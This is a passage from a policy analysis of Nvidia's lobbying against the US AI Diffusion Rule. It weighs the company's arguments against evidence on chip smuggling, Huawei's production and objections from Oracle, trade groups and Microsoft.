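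"Tightening" could refer equally to the AI Diffusion Rule or to restrictions that some Trump officials wanted on the less advanced chips Nvidia still sold to China. Lai and colleagues wrote that Nvidia had "lobbied furiously in recent weeks" against the global controls, so Huang probably raised them in his first meeting with the president, though this is an inference. Neither report suggests that Trump promised him anything, and news of the reversal came out more than three months later.

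An April report by OPB (2025) is better evidence that Nvidia could bargain with the White House, although it concerns a different restriction. It says the administration shelved planned limits on the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China, after the company promised new investment in American data centres. Only one anonymous source linked the decision to the promise. Nvidia later dated the new H20 controls to 9 April, the same day as OPB's report, so the reprieve was either very short or not real.

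### Huang in Washington, 30 April

Huang was making his case openly by 30 April, when he appeared at the Hill and Valley Forum, a gathering of technology executives and lawmakers at the US Capitol, and spoke briefly to reporters. King and Hordern (2025), in *Nvidia CEO urges Trump to change rules for AI chip exports*, reported that he wanted the administration to "accelerate the diffusion of American AI technology around the world". This became his standard line. Huang wanted the government to encourage "diffusion", a word BIS had used for something that needed careful management.

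He supported this by warning the reporters that China was "right behind us", and he singled out Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company that also designs AI chips, as a competitor.

Huang said that he was unsure what "the new diffusion rule" would be, but that it had to recognise how fundamentally the world had changed since "the previous diffusion rule". He did not ask for an end to all controls. The rule he called "previous" was still due to bind exporters in 15 days. A week before news of the reversal broke, he was already talking as if the Biden version was finished and only its replacement was undecided. He may have heard this from officials or read it in the newspapers.

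### The lobbying disclosures

Companies that lobby the federal government must file quarterly reports. Nvidia's *Lobbying Report* (2025) for January to March is the best documentary evidence that the company lobbied on this specific rule. Under trade issues, it lists export controls and "Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Interim Final Rule (IFR) 00636". The number comes from the AI Diffusion Rule's Federal Register document number, 2025-00636. Finkle signed the report on 25 April.

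On trade issues, Nvidia reported contacting both houses of Congress, the Treasury Department and the Commerce Department, which would have to withdraw the rule. It also reported contacting three parts of the president's staff: the National Security Council, the National Economic Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy.

The report names two lobbyists, Finkle and Stewart Barber, both Nvidia employees. Barber had worked for the US Trade Representative from 2017 to 2019 and then in the White House until January 2021. Nearly all of that was during Trump's first term, so Nvidia had an employee who knew how a Trump White House worked and probably knew some of the people returning to it.

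Nvidia spent $940,000 on lobbying in the quarter, according to Quiver Quantitative, a site that tracks these filings. This covers all its lobbying, including on energy, the workforce and chip manufacturing, and the filing does not break the total down by subject. Axios reported in *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) that the figure had risen to $1.9 million by the third quarter.

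| Period | Nvidia's reported lobbying spending | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, full year | $90,000 | Goldman |
| 2023, full year | $500,000 | Goldman |
| January–March 2025 | $940,000 | Quiver Quantitative |
| July–September 2025 | $1,900,000 | Axios |

In the first three months of 2025, Nvidia spent almost twice as much on lobbying as in all of 2023 and more than ten times as much as in all of 2022. This was still very little for a company of its size, about $1 for every $47,000 of revenue in the financial quarter that ended in April. Even in the third quarter, Nvidia spent less than Meta ($5.8 million), Amazon ($4.4 million), Google ($3.6 million), Apple ($2.5 million) or Microsoft ($2 million).

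The timing of Nvidia's lobbying spending is also evidence against the idea that it simply bought the reversal. Axios describes the third quarter as the first in which Nvidia spent more than $1 million, so it must have spent no more than that from April to June, the quarter of the reversal. Nvidia roughly doubled its spending after the reversal, when it had other chip restrictions to fight.

Nvidia did not have to disclose in its lobbying reports what its lobbyists asked for, whom they met or when. The quarter began on 1 January, when Biden was still president, so some of the contacts with Commerce and the White House may have been last attempts to stop his officials from issuing the rule. Huang is not listed as a lobbyist, and the reports omit his meeting with Trump in the same quarter. The disclosures are a poor measure of the campaign if that meeting mattered more than the work of Finkle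 and Barber.

Two trade groups that opposed the rule also represented Nvidia indirectly, the Semiconductor Industry Association and the main information technology trade group. Nvidia lists both memberships in a description of its policy work, but says that membership does not mean it agrees with an association on any particular issue.

### What Nvidia said when the rule fell

News that the administration would drop the rule broke on 7 May. Nvidia's shares rose 3 per cent and then lost most of the gain, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). An Nvidia spokesperson welcomed "the Administration's leadership and new direction on AI policy" and said that America now had a "once-in-a-generation opportunity to lead the next industrial revolution". The spokesperson also promised well-paid American jobs, infrastructure built with American equipment and a smaller trade deficit, all of which were priorities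 of Trump's. Finkle's post in January had not mentioned the deficit.

Nvidia prematurely described the rule as "revoked" when its text was still in the law. Axios' *Trump to scrap Biden's "AI diffusion rule" Thursday in win for chipmakers* (2025) reported that officials were still working on a replacement, so Nvidia did not know what rules it would face next.

Huang gave a fuller reaction later that month at Computex, a technology trade show in Taipei. Some coverage confused two of his arguments. BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO praises Trump move to scrap some AI export curbs* (2025), a Reuters story, presents his remark that export control "was a failure" as a criticism of the AI Diffusion Rule. In the partial transcript in Tom's Hardware's *Export control was a failure* (2025), he makes that remark while answering a question about China. He had just claimed that Nvidia's share of the Chinese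 market had fallen from nearly 95 per cent to 50 per cent in four years, and that Chinese researchers had continued their work anyway. The AI Diffusion Rule was too recent to have caused that loss.

Huang said the goal of the AI Diffusion Rule had been to limit the spread of AI, and that "President Trump realizes it's exactly the wrong goal". In his view, the rule assumed that only the United States could supply AI technology. He argued that because other countries could supply it too, America should spread its own as widely and quickly as possible. He called the change "a great reversal of a wrong policy". When a Wall Street Journal reporter asked whether it would last, he said he did not know the details because the new policy had not come out.

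Huang told investors on the 28 May earnings call that Trump had called the rule counterproductive and had proposed to promote American technology with trusted partners. Huang had joined the president in the Middle East that month to announce a 500-megawatt project in Saudi Arabia and a 5-gigawatt campus in the United Arab Emirates. Both countries were in the rule's middle tier, and its limits would have constrained projects of that size.

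The benefit of withdrawing the rule was less obvious elsewhere. Huang listed nine countries that were building national AI data centres, and all except India were allies that the rule would have left almost unrestricted.

Nvidia did not put a value on the withdrawal of the AI Diffusion Rule, but it said it expected the H20 controls to cost it about $8 billion in revenue in the following quarter alone. This is partly because Nvidia already had H20 orders that it could not fill, whereas the AI Diffusion Rule would mainly have limited future sales.

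Huang also criticised the H20 controls, but more carefully than Finkle had criticised Biden's rule. He attacked the assumption that China could not make AI chips, but attributed that assumption to "the US" rather than to Trump. When asked about future sales to China, he said the president had a plan and a vision, "and I trust him". Fortune (2025) described him as "walking a fine line" between criticising the policy and provoking the president.

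An analyst also asked Huang whether the end of the AI Diffusion Rule made him more confident about growth. Huang called it one of "four positive surprises" since the start of the year, along with rising demand for AI models that reason step by step and for AI in offices and factories. He credited Trump and did not mention Nvidia's campaign. "Surprise" would be an odd word if Trump had privately assured him in January that the rule would end, though executives on earnings calls have good reason to present good news as new.

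## Nvidia's arguments and the replies to them

Nvidia made four main arguments against the AI Diffusion Rule. It said the rule covered ordinary computing and brought no security benefit, that it would push buyers towards Chinese chips, that it put officials in charge of product design and markets, and that the Biden administration had written it in secret and issued it in its last days. Later events have weakened the argument about Chinese chips the most. The argument about markets was largely right, and some supporters liked the rule because it gave officials that control.

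### Was it a rule about gaming computers?

In a post NVIDIA published in January 2025, Ned Finkle claimed that the rule would control gaming technology. This was misleading, because the rule's exceptions covered gaming chips for almost all buyers outside the arms-embargoed countries.

The rule would also have changed little for most buyers of data-centre chips, because the small-order exception covered up to 1,700 H100s a year for each buyer. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and supported the rule, estimated in *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025) that this many chips would cost roughly $40 million. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), which criticised the rule but accepted its goals, argued that this allowance was more than research and small commercial projects typically need.

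Finkle was partly right about the technology, because gaming chips can do some of the work of data-centre chips. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) cites reports that Chinese companies run AI on Nvidia's RTX 3090 and 4090 gaming cards. Nvidia's driver software stops these cards from exchanging data directly, which slows down large clusters, but in 2024 a start-up released altered drivers that remove the block on the 4090. However, this is a reason to think the rule controlled too little, and Nvidia also uses its own software to separate gaming chips from data-centre chips.

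### How many chips reach China

Finkle also wrote that the rule would "do nothing to enhance U.S. security". In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, Heim (2025), a researcher at the think tank RAND, saw a wider purpose in the rule and described computing power as leverage that the United States could use to shape how AI spreads. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains how caps might work against diversion. Because officials cannot watch every buyer, caps would shrink the surplus of chips abroad and steer large purchases towards operators that officials could audit.

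The value of doing this depends on how many chips smugglers move. CNAS, a third think tank, argued in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that smuggling was probably big enough to undermine the controls significantly. One reason it gave was that American chips are better and more plentiful than anything Chinese companies can buy legally, which creates an incentive to smuggle. According to the accompanying release, *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025), smugglers may have moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024. The estimate multiplies the number of sellers on China's grey market by the number of chips each one handles.

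The most detailed estimate is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, approached the total from both ends:

- On the export side, it added up the chips named in indictments and press investigations, discounted doubtful allegations, and scaled up for cases nobody had caught. It assumed that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light, a figure influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. This gave a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents.
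- On the Chinese side, it used the CNAS method of sellers times volume, and added an allowance for chips that bypass the grey market. This gave about 700,000.

| Source | Period | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | about 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk, as given by Epoch AI | to end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
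| Epoch AI | to end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

These estimates partly depend on one another, since ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI borrowed part of its model from CNAS. Two cases make up about nine-tenths of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions. One is an indictment of employees of the server maker Supermicro, and the other concerns chips apparently missing from the Malaysian data centres of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. The detection rate is also close to a guess, and the same evidence implies eight times as much smuggling if investigators catch 10 per cent of it as if they catch 80 per cent.

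Still, even the low end of Epoch AI's range for smuggling is nearly six times the country cap of 50,000 H100s, and the median is about a third of all the AI computing power in China. Smuggling on that scale is a serious problem for the older controls.

### Would the caps have stopped the smugglers?

Much of the chip smuggling to China happened too early for the rule to prevent it, because exporters did not have to comply until 15 May 2025. Epoch AI estimates that about 159,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled in 2024 and 480,000 in 2025. US prosecutors say that servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May 2025 through the Supermicro scheme alone.

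After that date, the rule would probably have made the biggest schemes much harder. Prosecutors say the front company in the Supermicro case could not have stored or used most of the servers it bought. A middle-tier company buying on that scale would have needed licences or validated end user (VEU) status, and a VEU would have had difficulty explaining an empty building to the outside assessor who checked it each year. The chips apparently missing from Megaspeed's sites amount to about 111,000 H100-equivalents, more than even a doubled cap for Malaysia would have allowed.

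Smaller smuggling schemes could have continued under the rule. One case on Epoch AI's list involves about 1,600 H100s and another involves 1,776, so a single buyer could have ordered all of the first lot and nearly all of the second without a licence. The rule counted a corporate group as one buyer, but officials could enforce this only if they knew which companies belonged together. To move 480,000 H100-equivalents a year, smugglers would have needed about 280 apparently unconnected companies, each using its full allowance. That would have been difficult, but not obviously impossible for an industry with hundreds of millions of dollars at stake.

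Supporters and friendly critics saw this weakness. The Carnegie Endowment suggested cutting the small-order limit to around 300 H100s, then doubling it annually for three years as chips improved. With a limit of 300, moving the same number of chips would take 1,600 companies.

In its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), sent on 29 April, Anthropic also asked the government to lower the limit, but left the number to the agencies that review applications. It asked for more money for enforcement, and for a way for middle-tier countries with good security to move up a tier or get more chips by signing agreements against smuggling. It also asked the government to keep the rule in force while making any changes.

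Some of Anthropic's evidence was weak. Its example of a smuggler who hid processors in a fake pregnancy bump comes from an article about Intel desktop chips. Another case involved 53,000 chips worth $12 million, or about $226 each, when an H100 cost roughly $25,000, so they were almost certainly not AI accelerators. The comment also cites stronger evidence, a fraud case in Singapore over $390 million of servers, in which prosecutors alleged that firms had sent Nvidia chips to DeepSeek.

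The best argument for a worldwide licence requirement is that smugglers move to countries the controls don't cover. The 2023 controls covered the Gulf and Central Asia, and smuggling then appeared in South-East Asia. In May 2025, the Carnegie Endowment predicted that controls there would push smuggling to places such as India or Latin America. The Trump administration nevertheless went back to adding countries one group at a time. By the time it required licences for Malaysia and Singapore, in November 2026, smugglers had had years in which they could route chips through those countries.

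Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad. Epoch AI's estimates exclude these rentals because they are generally legal. CSIS expected ByteDance, TikTok's owner, to lease 628 megawatts of data-centre capacity in Malaysia by 2027. A cap on Malaysia's chips would have limited what ByteDance could rent there, whether or not anyone was smuggling chips.

### Does limiting chips still matter?

A more fundamental version of the "no security gain" argument is that advances in software make hardware limits pointless. Gupta and colleagues examined Hunyuan-Large, a model released in 2024 by the Chinese company Tencent. Tencent trained it on H20s, which Nvidia could then legally sell to China. Tencent used a design that activates only part of the model at a time, numbers with fewer bits, and software that splits a model too big for one chip across many. Gupta and colleagues concluded that such advances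 had eroded the advantage the controls were supposed to protect.

DeepSeek's success a few weeks later seemed to confirm this. But DeepSeek's own founder, whom Anthropic quotes, called the embargo on high-end chips the company's main constraint and estimated that Chinese developers might need up to four times as much computing power as American ones to get the same result. According to RAND's *DeepSeek's Success Reveals the Need for Smarter U.S. Export Controls* (2025), Heim and a colleague, Ashley Lin, also saw the episode as a reason to improve the controls.

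Better software helps everyone, and a company that learns to do more with each chip usually still wants more chips. According to Epoch AI, smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, which Chinese companies would not pay if better software had made the chips unnecessary.

### Would capped buyers have turned to Huawei?

Nvidia argues that if a Malaysian company cannot get as many Nvidia chips as it wants, it will buy Chinese ones, and China will gain the customers, revenue and experience.

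Biden's officials had spent much of the previous year on this question, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025). They answered that China did not have the chips. It was still stockpiling and smuggling foreign chips for its own use, and Huawei did not appear to have equipped any data centre outside China with its own advanced chips. The officials thought the United States could set conditions as long as this remained true.

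They relied on estimates of Huawei's production, which vary by a factor of four for 2025. The lowest came from the Trump administration itself. In June 2025, a month after Commerce announced the end of the rule, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that Huawei could make just 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips that year and would deliver most of them within China (Bloomberg Law, *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025*, 2025). Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* cites unnamed people on Huawei's plans for the 910C, then its best chip. The Decoder reports a much higher figure from SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations worked out a middle scenario and a deliberately generous one to test whether Huawei could catch up even on favourable assumptions.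 Epoch AI has since produced its own estimate, based on how much memory Huawei could get.

| Source | Ascend chips, 2025 | Ascend chips, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kessler, in Bloomberg Law | 200,000 | – |
| Gulf News (910C only) | about 300,000 | 600,000 |
| McGuire, middle scenario | 400,000 | 1,000,000 |
| McGuire, high scenario | 800,000 | 2,000,000 |
| SemiAnalysis, in The Decoder | 805,000 | – |
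| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1,500,000 |

Some of the disagreement comes from people counting different things, because Huawei sells several kinds of Ascend chip and the 910C contains two large processor dies. But McGuire attributes another estimate to SemiAnalysis, of only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips for 2025, so the firm seems to have revised its view or counted differently. If Epoch AI is right, Kessler's estimate was too low by a factor of four.

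The higher estimates of Huawei's output do not support Nvidia's argument. Epoch AI converts Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026 to 880,000 H100-equivalents, against 23 million for Nvidia, so Huawei makes less than 4 per cent as much computing power. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's range, the figure is only 6 per cent. McGuire's generous scenario gives Huawei about 5 per cent in 2025 and 2 per cent in 2027. McGuire also estimates that the 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips Washington planned to let the United Arab Emirates buy in 2025 had half the processing power of Huawei's entire output that year.

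Huawei's main shortage is high-bandwidth memory. It has relied on stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory, and Epoch AI assumes it will use up the stockpile in 2026. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. China's capacity to make the processors has become less of a constraint. SemiAnalysis expected the chipmaker SMIC to have enough capacity, although Tom's Hardware cites an estimate that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a wafer into a packaged Ascend processor, compared with three at TSMC for similar technology.

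Nvidia could fairly answer that Huawei could win a few foreign buyers without matching Nvidia's total output. Five per cent of Huawei's 2026 production would be 44,000 H100-equivalents, nearly the rule's full cap for one country. Price might not be much of an obstacle either. Assuming prices of about $20,000 for Huawei's best 2026 chip and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300, Epoch AI finds that Nvidia's chip offers 3.4 times as much computing power per dollar but about the same memory speed per dollar, which matters most for some uses of trained models. However, it is unclear why Huawei would export chips while Chinese customers are queuing for them.

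### What Huawei sold abroad

So far Huawei has mostly sought foreign buyers for its Ascend chips rather than supplied them. In May 2025 a Malaysian minister announced the first deployment of the chips outside China, but the government was playing it down within days, according to Fortune (2025). That July, a Bloomberg story carried by Advisor Perspectives (2025) described approaches to the Emirates, Thailand and Saudi Arabia, and a possible deal for about 3,000 chips in Malaysia, though the deal's status was unclear. In December 2025 McGuire found no evidence of any large AI cluster outside China that a Chinese company owned and ran.

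Huawei's efforts to sell AI chips abroad picked up in 2026. In June it was still only considering Ascend chips for Latin America, according to its regional cloud chief (Patrick, 2026, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*). By September Malaysia was weighing the 910C for a $494 million national AI project, though the number of chips was unclear and Malaysia had not announced a supplier (Wang, 2026, *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud*). Washington had warned against using those chips (Stan, 2026, *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning*). Huawei was also exploring Egypt as a market (The Straits Times, 2026, *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*).

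On 30 November 2026 Huawei began selling overseas customers access to clusters of its newer Ascend 950 chips, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). However, customers can rent computing power without any chips leaving China. None of these reports confirms a large completed sale of Ascend chips to a middle-tier country.

This record does not settle what would have happened under the rule, because middle-tier buyers never faced the caps. They could buy Nvidia chips, so they had little reason to wait for Huawei's. The production figures are better evidence, since Huawei would have been short of chips with or without the rule. The caps were set only through the end of 2027, and Huawei looks unlikely to have many chips to spare before then.

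Huawei has also pursued customers that the caps would not have affected. It planned to launch its AI chips in late 2026 in South Korea, one of the 18 favoured allies, because demand for AI infrastructure was rising there (Chen, 2026, *Huawei's Ascend AI chips target South Korea in new Nvidia challenge*).

Some of Trump's officials took Huawei more seriously than these figures warrant. A December letter from the House China Select Committee (2025) quotes a report that White House officials had found that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system performed as well as a comparable Nvidia system. The Huawei system has 384 chips and the Nvidia system has 72, so Huawei, which is short of chips, needs more than five times as many for the same performance.

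### Partners who might look elsewhere

CSIS agreed that Huawei could not replace Nvidia in the short term. It was more worried that middle-tier countries would gradually stop relying on the United States. A group of them might build AI systems that were good enough, though less advanced than the best, and use open-weight models, which the rule exempted and which Chinese companies increasingly supply. Poland and the Baltic states would resent being placed in the middle tier after years of supporting American security policy.

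Defenders replied that the caps would affect few countries, because hardly any were building on that scale. The figures broadly support them. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) found that the United States had about 75 per cent of the performance in its dataset and China 15 per cent, while all other countries, including allies, had the remaining 10 per cent. The dataset covers only an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. CSIS objected that people resent being forbidden to try something even when they are unlikely to succeed. It also named countries with serious plans to build, above all Malaysia, whose data-centre capacity was on course to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027.

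The Carnegie Endowment proposed keeping the tiers but moving more countries into the top one, including Israel, Switzerland, Iceland and the whole European Union. It also wanted a larger allowance for India, which would otherwise have hit the cap quickly. These changes would have avoided much of the diplomatic damage with little extra risk, because Carnegie judged the risk of smuggling to be low in the countries it proposed to promote.

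The distrust that CSIS described did not depend on this one rule. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) discusses a Commerce Department order of June 2026 that required Anthropic to get licences before giving any foreigner access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone, and customers in allied countries lost them without warning. Woodward and Rogoyski advise smaller countries to negotiate guarantees and keep open-weight models as a hedge, but conclude that almost none could train frontier models at the leaders' pace. Few resentful partners could therefore do more than reduce their dependence.

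### Officials, product design and markets

Finkle complained that the rule would impose "bureaucratic control" over how companies design and market chips, computers and software. This exaggerates the rule's text. BIS did not propose to approve designs, and according to the Carnegie Endowment, its control on model weights covered no model that existed when the rule came out.

The caps would still have influenced what Nvidia made, because more powerful chips would have used up a country's allowance faster. CSIS calculated that a quota of 50,000 H100s would cover about 22,000 of Nvidia's B200s or 13,000 of its GB300s. Such a quota gives a supplier a reason to improve whatever BIS does not count, such as memory. Nvidia had already done something similar with the H20, which has much less processing power than the standard H100 but more memory.

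Finkle's charge that the government wanted to "rig market outcomes" is rude but close to accurate, because the rule limited how many chips American cloud companies could put abroad. Anthropic praised those limits because it wanted the AI build-out to take place "in America and by American firms". It argued that data centres would otherwise follow subsidies and cheap energy overseas, as the production of chips, solar panels and batteries had done. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, since fewer sales to foreign buyers could have left more chips for companies like itself. It needs huge numbers of them, and it noted in its comment that a shortage was limiting American developers.

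Governments often intervene in markets for security reasons, so each limit should be judged by whether it improved security. The 7 per cent limit per country probably did not. The Carnegie Endowment wanted to drop it because companies would already have had to meet strict security standards and keep three-quarters of their chips in the United States and allied countries. The case for keeping chips at home also looked different by 2026, when CNAS (2026) called for aggressive exports to allies and democratic partners so that American AI companies could get enough data-centre capacity. It also recommended checking the location of chips to stop smuggling.

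The complaint about complexity had more merit than Finkle's phrase "regulatory morass" suggested. CSIS counted 19 separate requirements for universal VEU status. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* warned that tightening rules is easier than enforcing them, and Anthropic's request for more enforcement money implies a similar worry. The Carnegie Endowment attributed some of the complexity to compromises between agencies, but most of it to the problem itself. Without general rules, officials would have to negotiate country by country, and the deal that gave the Emirati company G42 access to Nvidia chips had taken months.

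### Secrecy and timing

Nvidia was right that BIS did not consult the public before issuing the rule, but BIS usually doesn't. Congress had already given the executive branch the power to write export controls, so the rule did not require the "proper legislative review" that Nvidia said it lacked.

Nvidia knew about the rule before it was published, though. Drafts leaked, according to the Carnegie Endowment, and the company was already lobbying against it. On 2 January, a House committee on China wrote to the administration to encourage it to go ahead with the rule. After publication, the public had 120 days to comment. Nvidia had plenty of chances to object, but Biden's officials disagreed with its objections.

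A drawback of advance notice is that buyers can stockpile. Anthropic claimed that Chinese firms were doing so "aggressively" before the May compliance date, but the figures it gave concern other controls. They include $16 billion of Chinese orders for the H20 before the US government restricted it. Those orders make stockpiling ahead of the AI Diffusion Rule plausible but don't show that it happened.

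Nvidia's strongest procedural complaint is about timing. The rule depended on work that would take years, such as negotiating assurances with foreign governments, approving data centres and adjusting the caps as chips improved. The Biden administration left all of it to successors who had not agreed to the plan. Officials had been dealing with the problem since they extended licensing to the Gulf in 2023, and they spent much of 2024 arguing about whether China could fill the gap. A simpler rule issued in mid-2024 would have given them time to sign the first agreements and find out whether the caps worked.

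## Objections from other companies, Congress and foreign governments

Many others also opposed the AI Diffusion Rule, but few wanted quite the same thing as Nvidia. Oracle wanted BIS to withdraw the rule and start again with a public draft. Microsoft wanted to drop the limits on chip numbers but keep the security standards. The Republican senators who wrote to the Commerce Department asked for a replacement, and European officials wanted to know why the United States had split EU members into two groups.

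### Chip sellers and cloud companies

Nvidia had warned investors that the rule would favour the few companies with universal validated end user (VEU) status. The most likely candidates were cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, which could have rented computing power to foreign customers that the caps prevented from buying chips. AMD, Nvidia's smaller rival, sells chips and had no comparable way to offset lost sales.

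Data Center Dynamics described the draft as a proposal to make American tech giants "global gatekeepers for AI chips". The rule's supporters in government apparently used this as a selling point. Ken Glueck, an executive vice president at Oracle, complained that these supporters claimed to be protecting the big American cloud companies from foreign competition, and said the help wasn't needed.

Larger cloud companies gained more, because the VEU limits were percentages of the chips a company already owned. CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips, had more than 250,000 of them by May 2025, according to its chief executive's Senate testimony (Lima-Strong 2025, *Transcript*). Ignoring differences between chips, universal VEU status would have let CoreWeave put about 17,500 in any one middle-tier country, while a company with two million could have put 140,000 there.

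### Oracle's three posts

Oracle publicly attacked the rule before Nvidia did. Glueck (2024), in *Flood the Zone or Circle the Wagons*, called the draft the worst technology idea any government had ever had. He published the post on 19 December, more than three weeks before the rule came out.

His main argument was that AI chips work in large groups, so a buyer who cannot get the best ones can link more of the weaker ones instead. He named this "Mario's Law", after the video game, and expected Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent to use it, with subsidies from Beijing, to supply the countries whose chip supply the rule limited. The technical point is sound, but it works against his conclusion, because a supplier with weaker chips needs more of them and Huawei could not make enough even for China.

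Glueck (2025), in *Export Control Diffusion Confusion*, was more specific about which controls Oracle would accept. He said the government had to control the use of AI chips abroad to design weapons of mass destruction and to develop frontier models that might lead to artificial general intelligence. He argued that BIS could have written a rule for these uses and for particular buyers of very large numbers of chips, but had instead regulated nearly the whole commercial cloud industry, including chips that ran banking software and hospital systems.

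Glueck thought such chips posed little risk of diversion because a cloud company keeps them in its own buildings, earns money from them and knows where they are. A cluster big enough to train a frontier model also draws so much electricity that nobody could hide it. This is a good argument for lighter rules for American cloud companies, but it does little to justify Nvidia's sales to foreign ones. It also covers only the physical movement of chips, not remote access to them. In a letter of 2 January, the leaders of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) cited a press report that Chinese entities had used restricted chips through Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services.

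He wrote that the rule would shrink the global chip market for American firms by 80 per cent, a figure that is hard to believe. Customers in the United States alone provided 47 per cent of Nvidia's revenue that year, and the allies would have kept almost unrestricted access, so he can't have been measuring by sales.

*America Last?* (Glueck, 2025), Oracle's third post, came out on 4 February, after the rule was in force, and contains Glueck's best criticism of the VEU limits. The limits were percentages of a company's total chips, so a company that installed more in the United States, even to run games or office software, could send more abroad. He argued that chips in Texas have no bearing on whether a given number of chips in another country is a security problem. The percentages are hard to justify by the risk of diversion alone. They make more sense as a way to keep most of the world's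 AI computing in America, which BIS also wanted.

He also pointed out that one control in the FedRAMP High security standard requires data centres to be in places under US jurisdiction, so by his count no data centre elsewhere met the standard. The rule asked for an equivalent standard, and BIS could perhaps have dropped that control for foreign sites, but companies would have wanted to know whether it would before spending money.

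Elsewhere Glueck overstated how tightly the rule limited companies with universal VEU status. Such a company could put up to 25 per cent of its chips in the middle tier and up to 7 per cent in any one country there. Glueck divided 25 by 7, got about 3.6, and concluded that the rule reduced the whole tier to three and a half countries and that most others would get nothing from these companies. That would be true only if a company put the full 7 per cent in each country it served; at half a per cent each, it could have served 50 countries.

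Oracle was hostile to the rule even though it was eligible for universal VEU status, possibly because its cloud business was smaller than Amazon's, Microsoft's or Google's and the percentage limits would have given it less room. Glueck also repeatedly raised the issue of data centres that Oracle would not fully control, such as those inside a bank, shared with another operator or built for a foreign government. The rule would have required each of these to meet the same security standard if it relied on Oracle's VEU status.

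Of the companies that spoke up, Oracle came closest to Nvidia's position. Oracle's Glueck wanted BIS to withdraw the rule entirely and publish a notice of proposed rulemaking, a draft that has no legal force until the public has commented. He wrote that no AI crisis was too urgent to wait 90 days. But he also said American industry did not oppose tighter controls on China, which Nvidia was unlikely to say because it still sold chips there.

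His posts are also useful as a record of the drafts, because they show what changed before publication:

| | Draft, as Glueck described it | Published rule |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured countries | 20, including Poland and Switzerland | 18, without them |
| Time before compliance | 60 days | 120 days |
| Small orders | All buyers in a country share one allowance | Each buyer has its own |
| Length | more than 200 pages | 168 pages |

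Glueck thought that the rule's substance had got worse. It had for Poland and Switzerland, but industry got 120 days to comply instead of 60 and a much more generous small-order exception. Companies' complaints in December and early January may have led to both changes, though BIS may have had its own reasons. The extra 60 days turned out to matter most, because a 60-day deadline would have fallen in mid-March, when Trump's officials had been in office for less than two months.

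### The trade groups

In a letter on 7 January, the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) urged Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo not to issue the rule. BusinessWorld's *Tech group urges US to halt rule that would limit global access* reports that ITI objected to the rule's limits on overseas sales of computing systems as arbitrary and warned that competitors would take the global market. ITI's members included the chipmakers AMD and Intel, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft, three of the companies the draft would have turned into gatekeepers.

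Six days later, ITI and five other business groups wrote to Biden. The groups included the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which represents chip companies, and SEMI, which represents chip equipment makers. The letter, NFTC's *Export Controls Rulemaking* (2025), is almost entirely about procedure. The groups complained that agencies were issuing long technical regulations without consulting industry, and that any mistakes would fall to an administration "which has had no hand in developing them". The letter does not mention the tiers, the country caps or VEU status.

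That was probably as much as such different members could agree on. A company that makes chip factory equipment did not much care how many H100s Poland could import, and the same letter includes a paragraph on a separate rule about high-bandwidth memory. The groups also complained of last-minute rules with "immediate effect", which was wrong about the AI Diffusion Rule. It took legal effect at once, but exporters had four months before they had to comply with most of it.

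The groups asked Biden to stop publishing last-minute regulations, but the AI Diffusion Rule came out the day they wrote. In a separate statement quoted by TecEx, SIA warned of "unintended and lasting damage" to the economy and offered to help write a better rule. Nvidia belonged to both ITI and SIA, but its own post that day was much ruder. Heise's *New export restrictions* contrasted ITI's moderate letter with Nvidia, which it accused of pandering to Trump.

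### Microsoft changes its public position

Microsoft had privately lobbied against the draft, according to the New York Times, but its first public response in January was that it could comply with the rule. It was one of the few companies that clearly could, because it had the money to meet the security standards and would have been an obvious candidate for universal VEU status.

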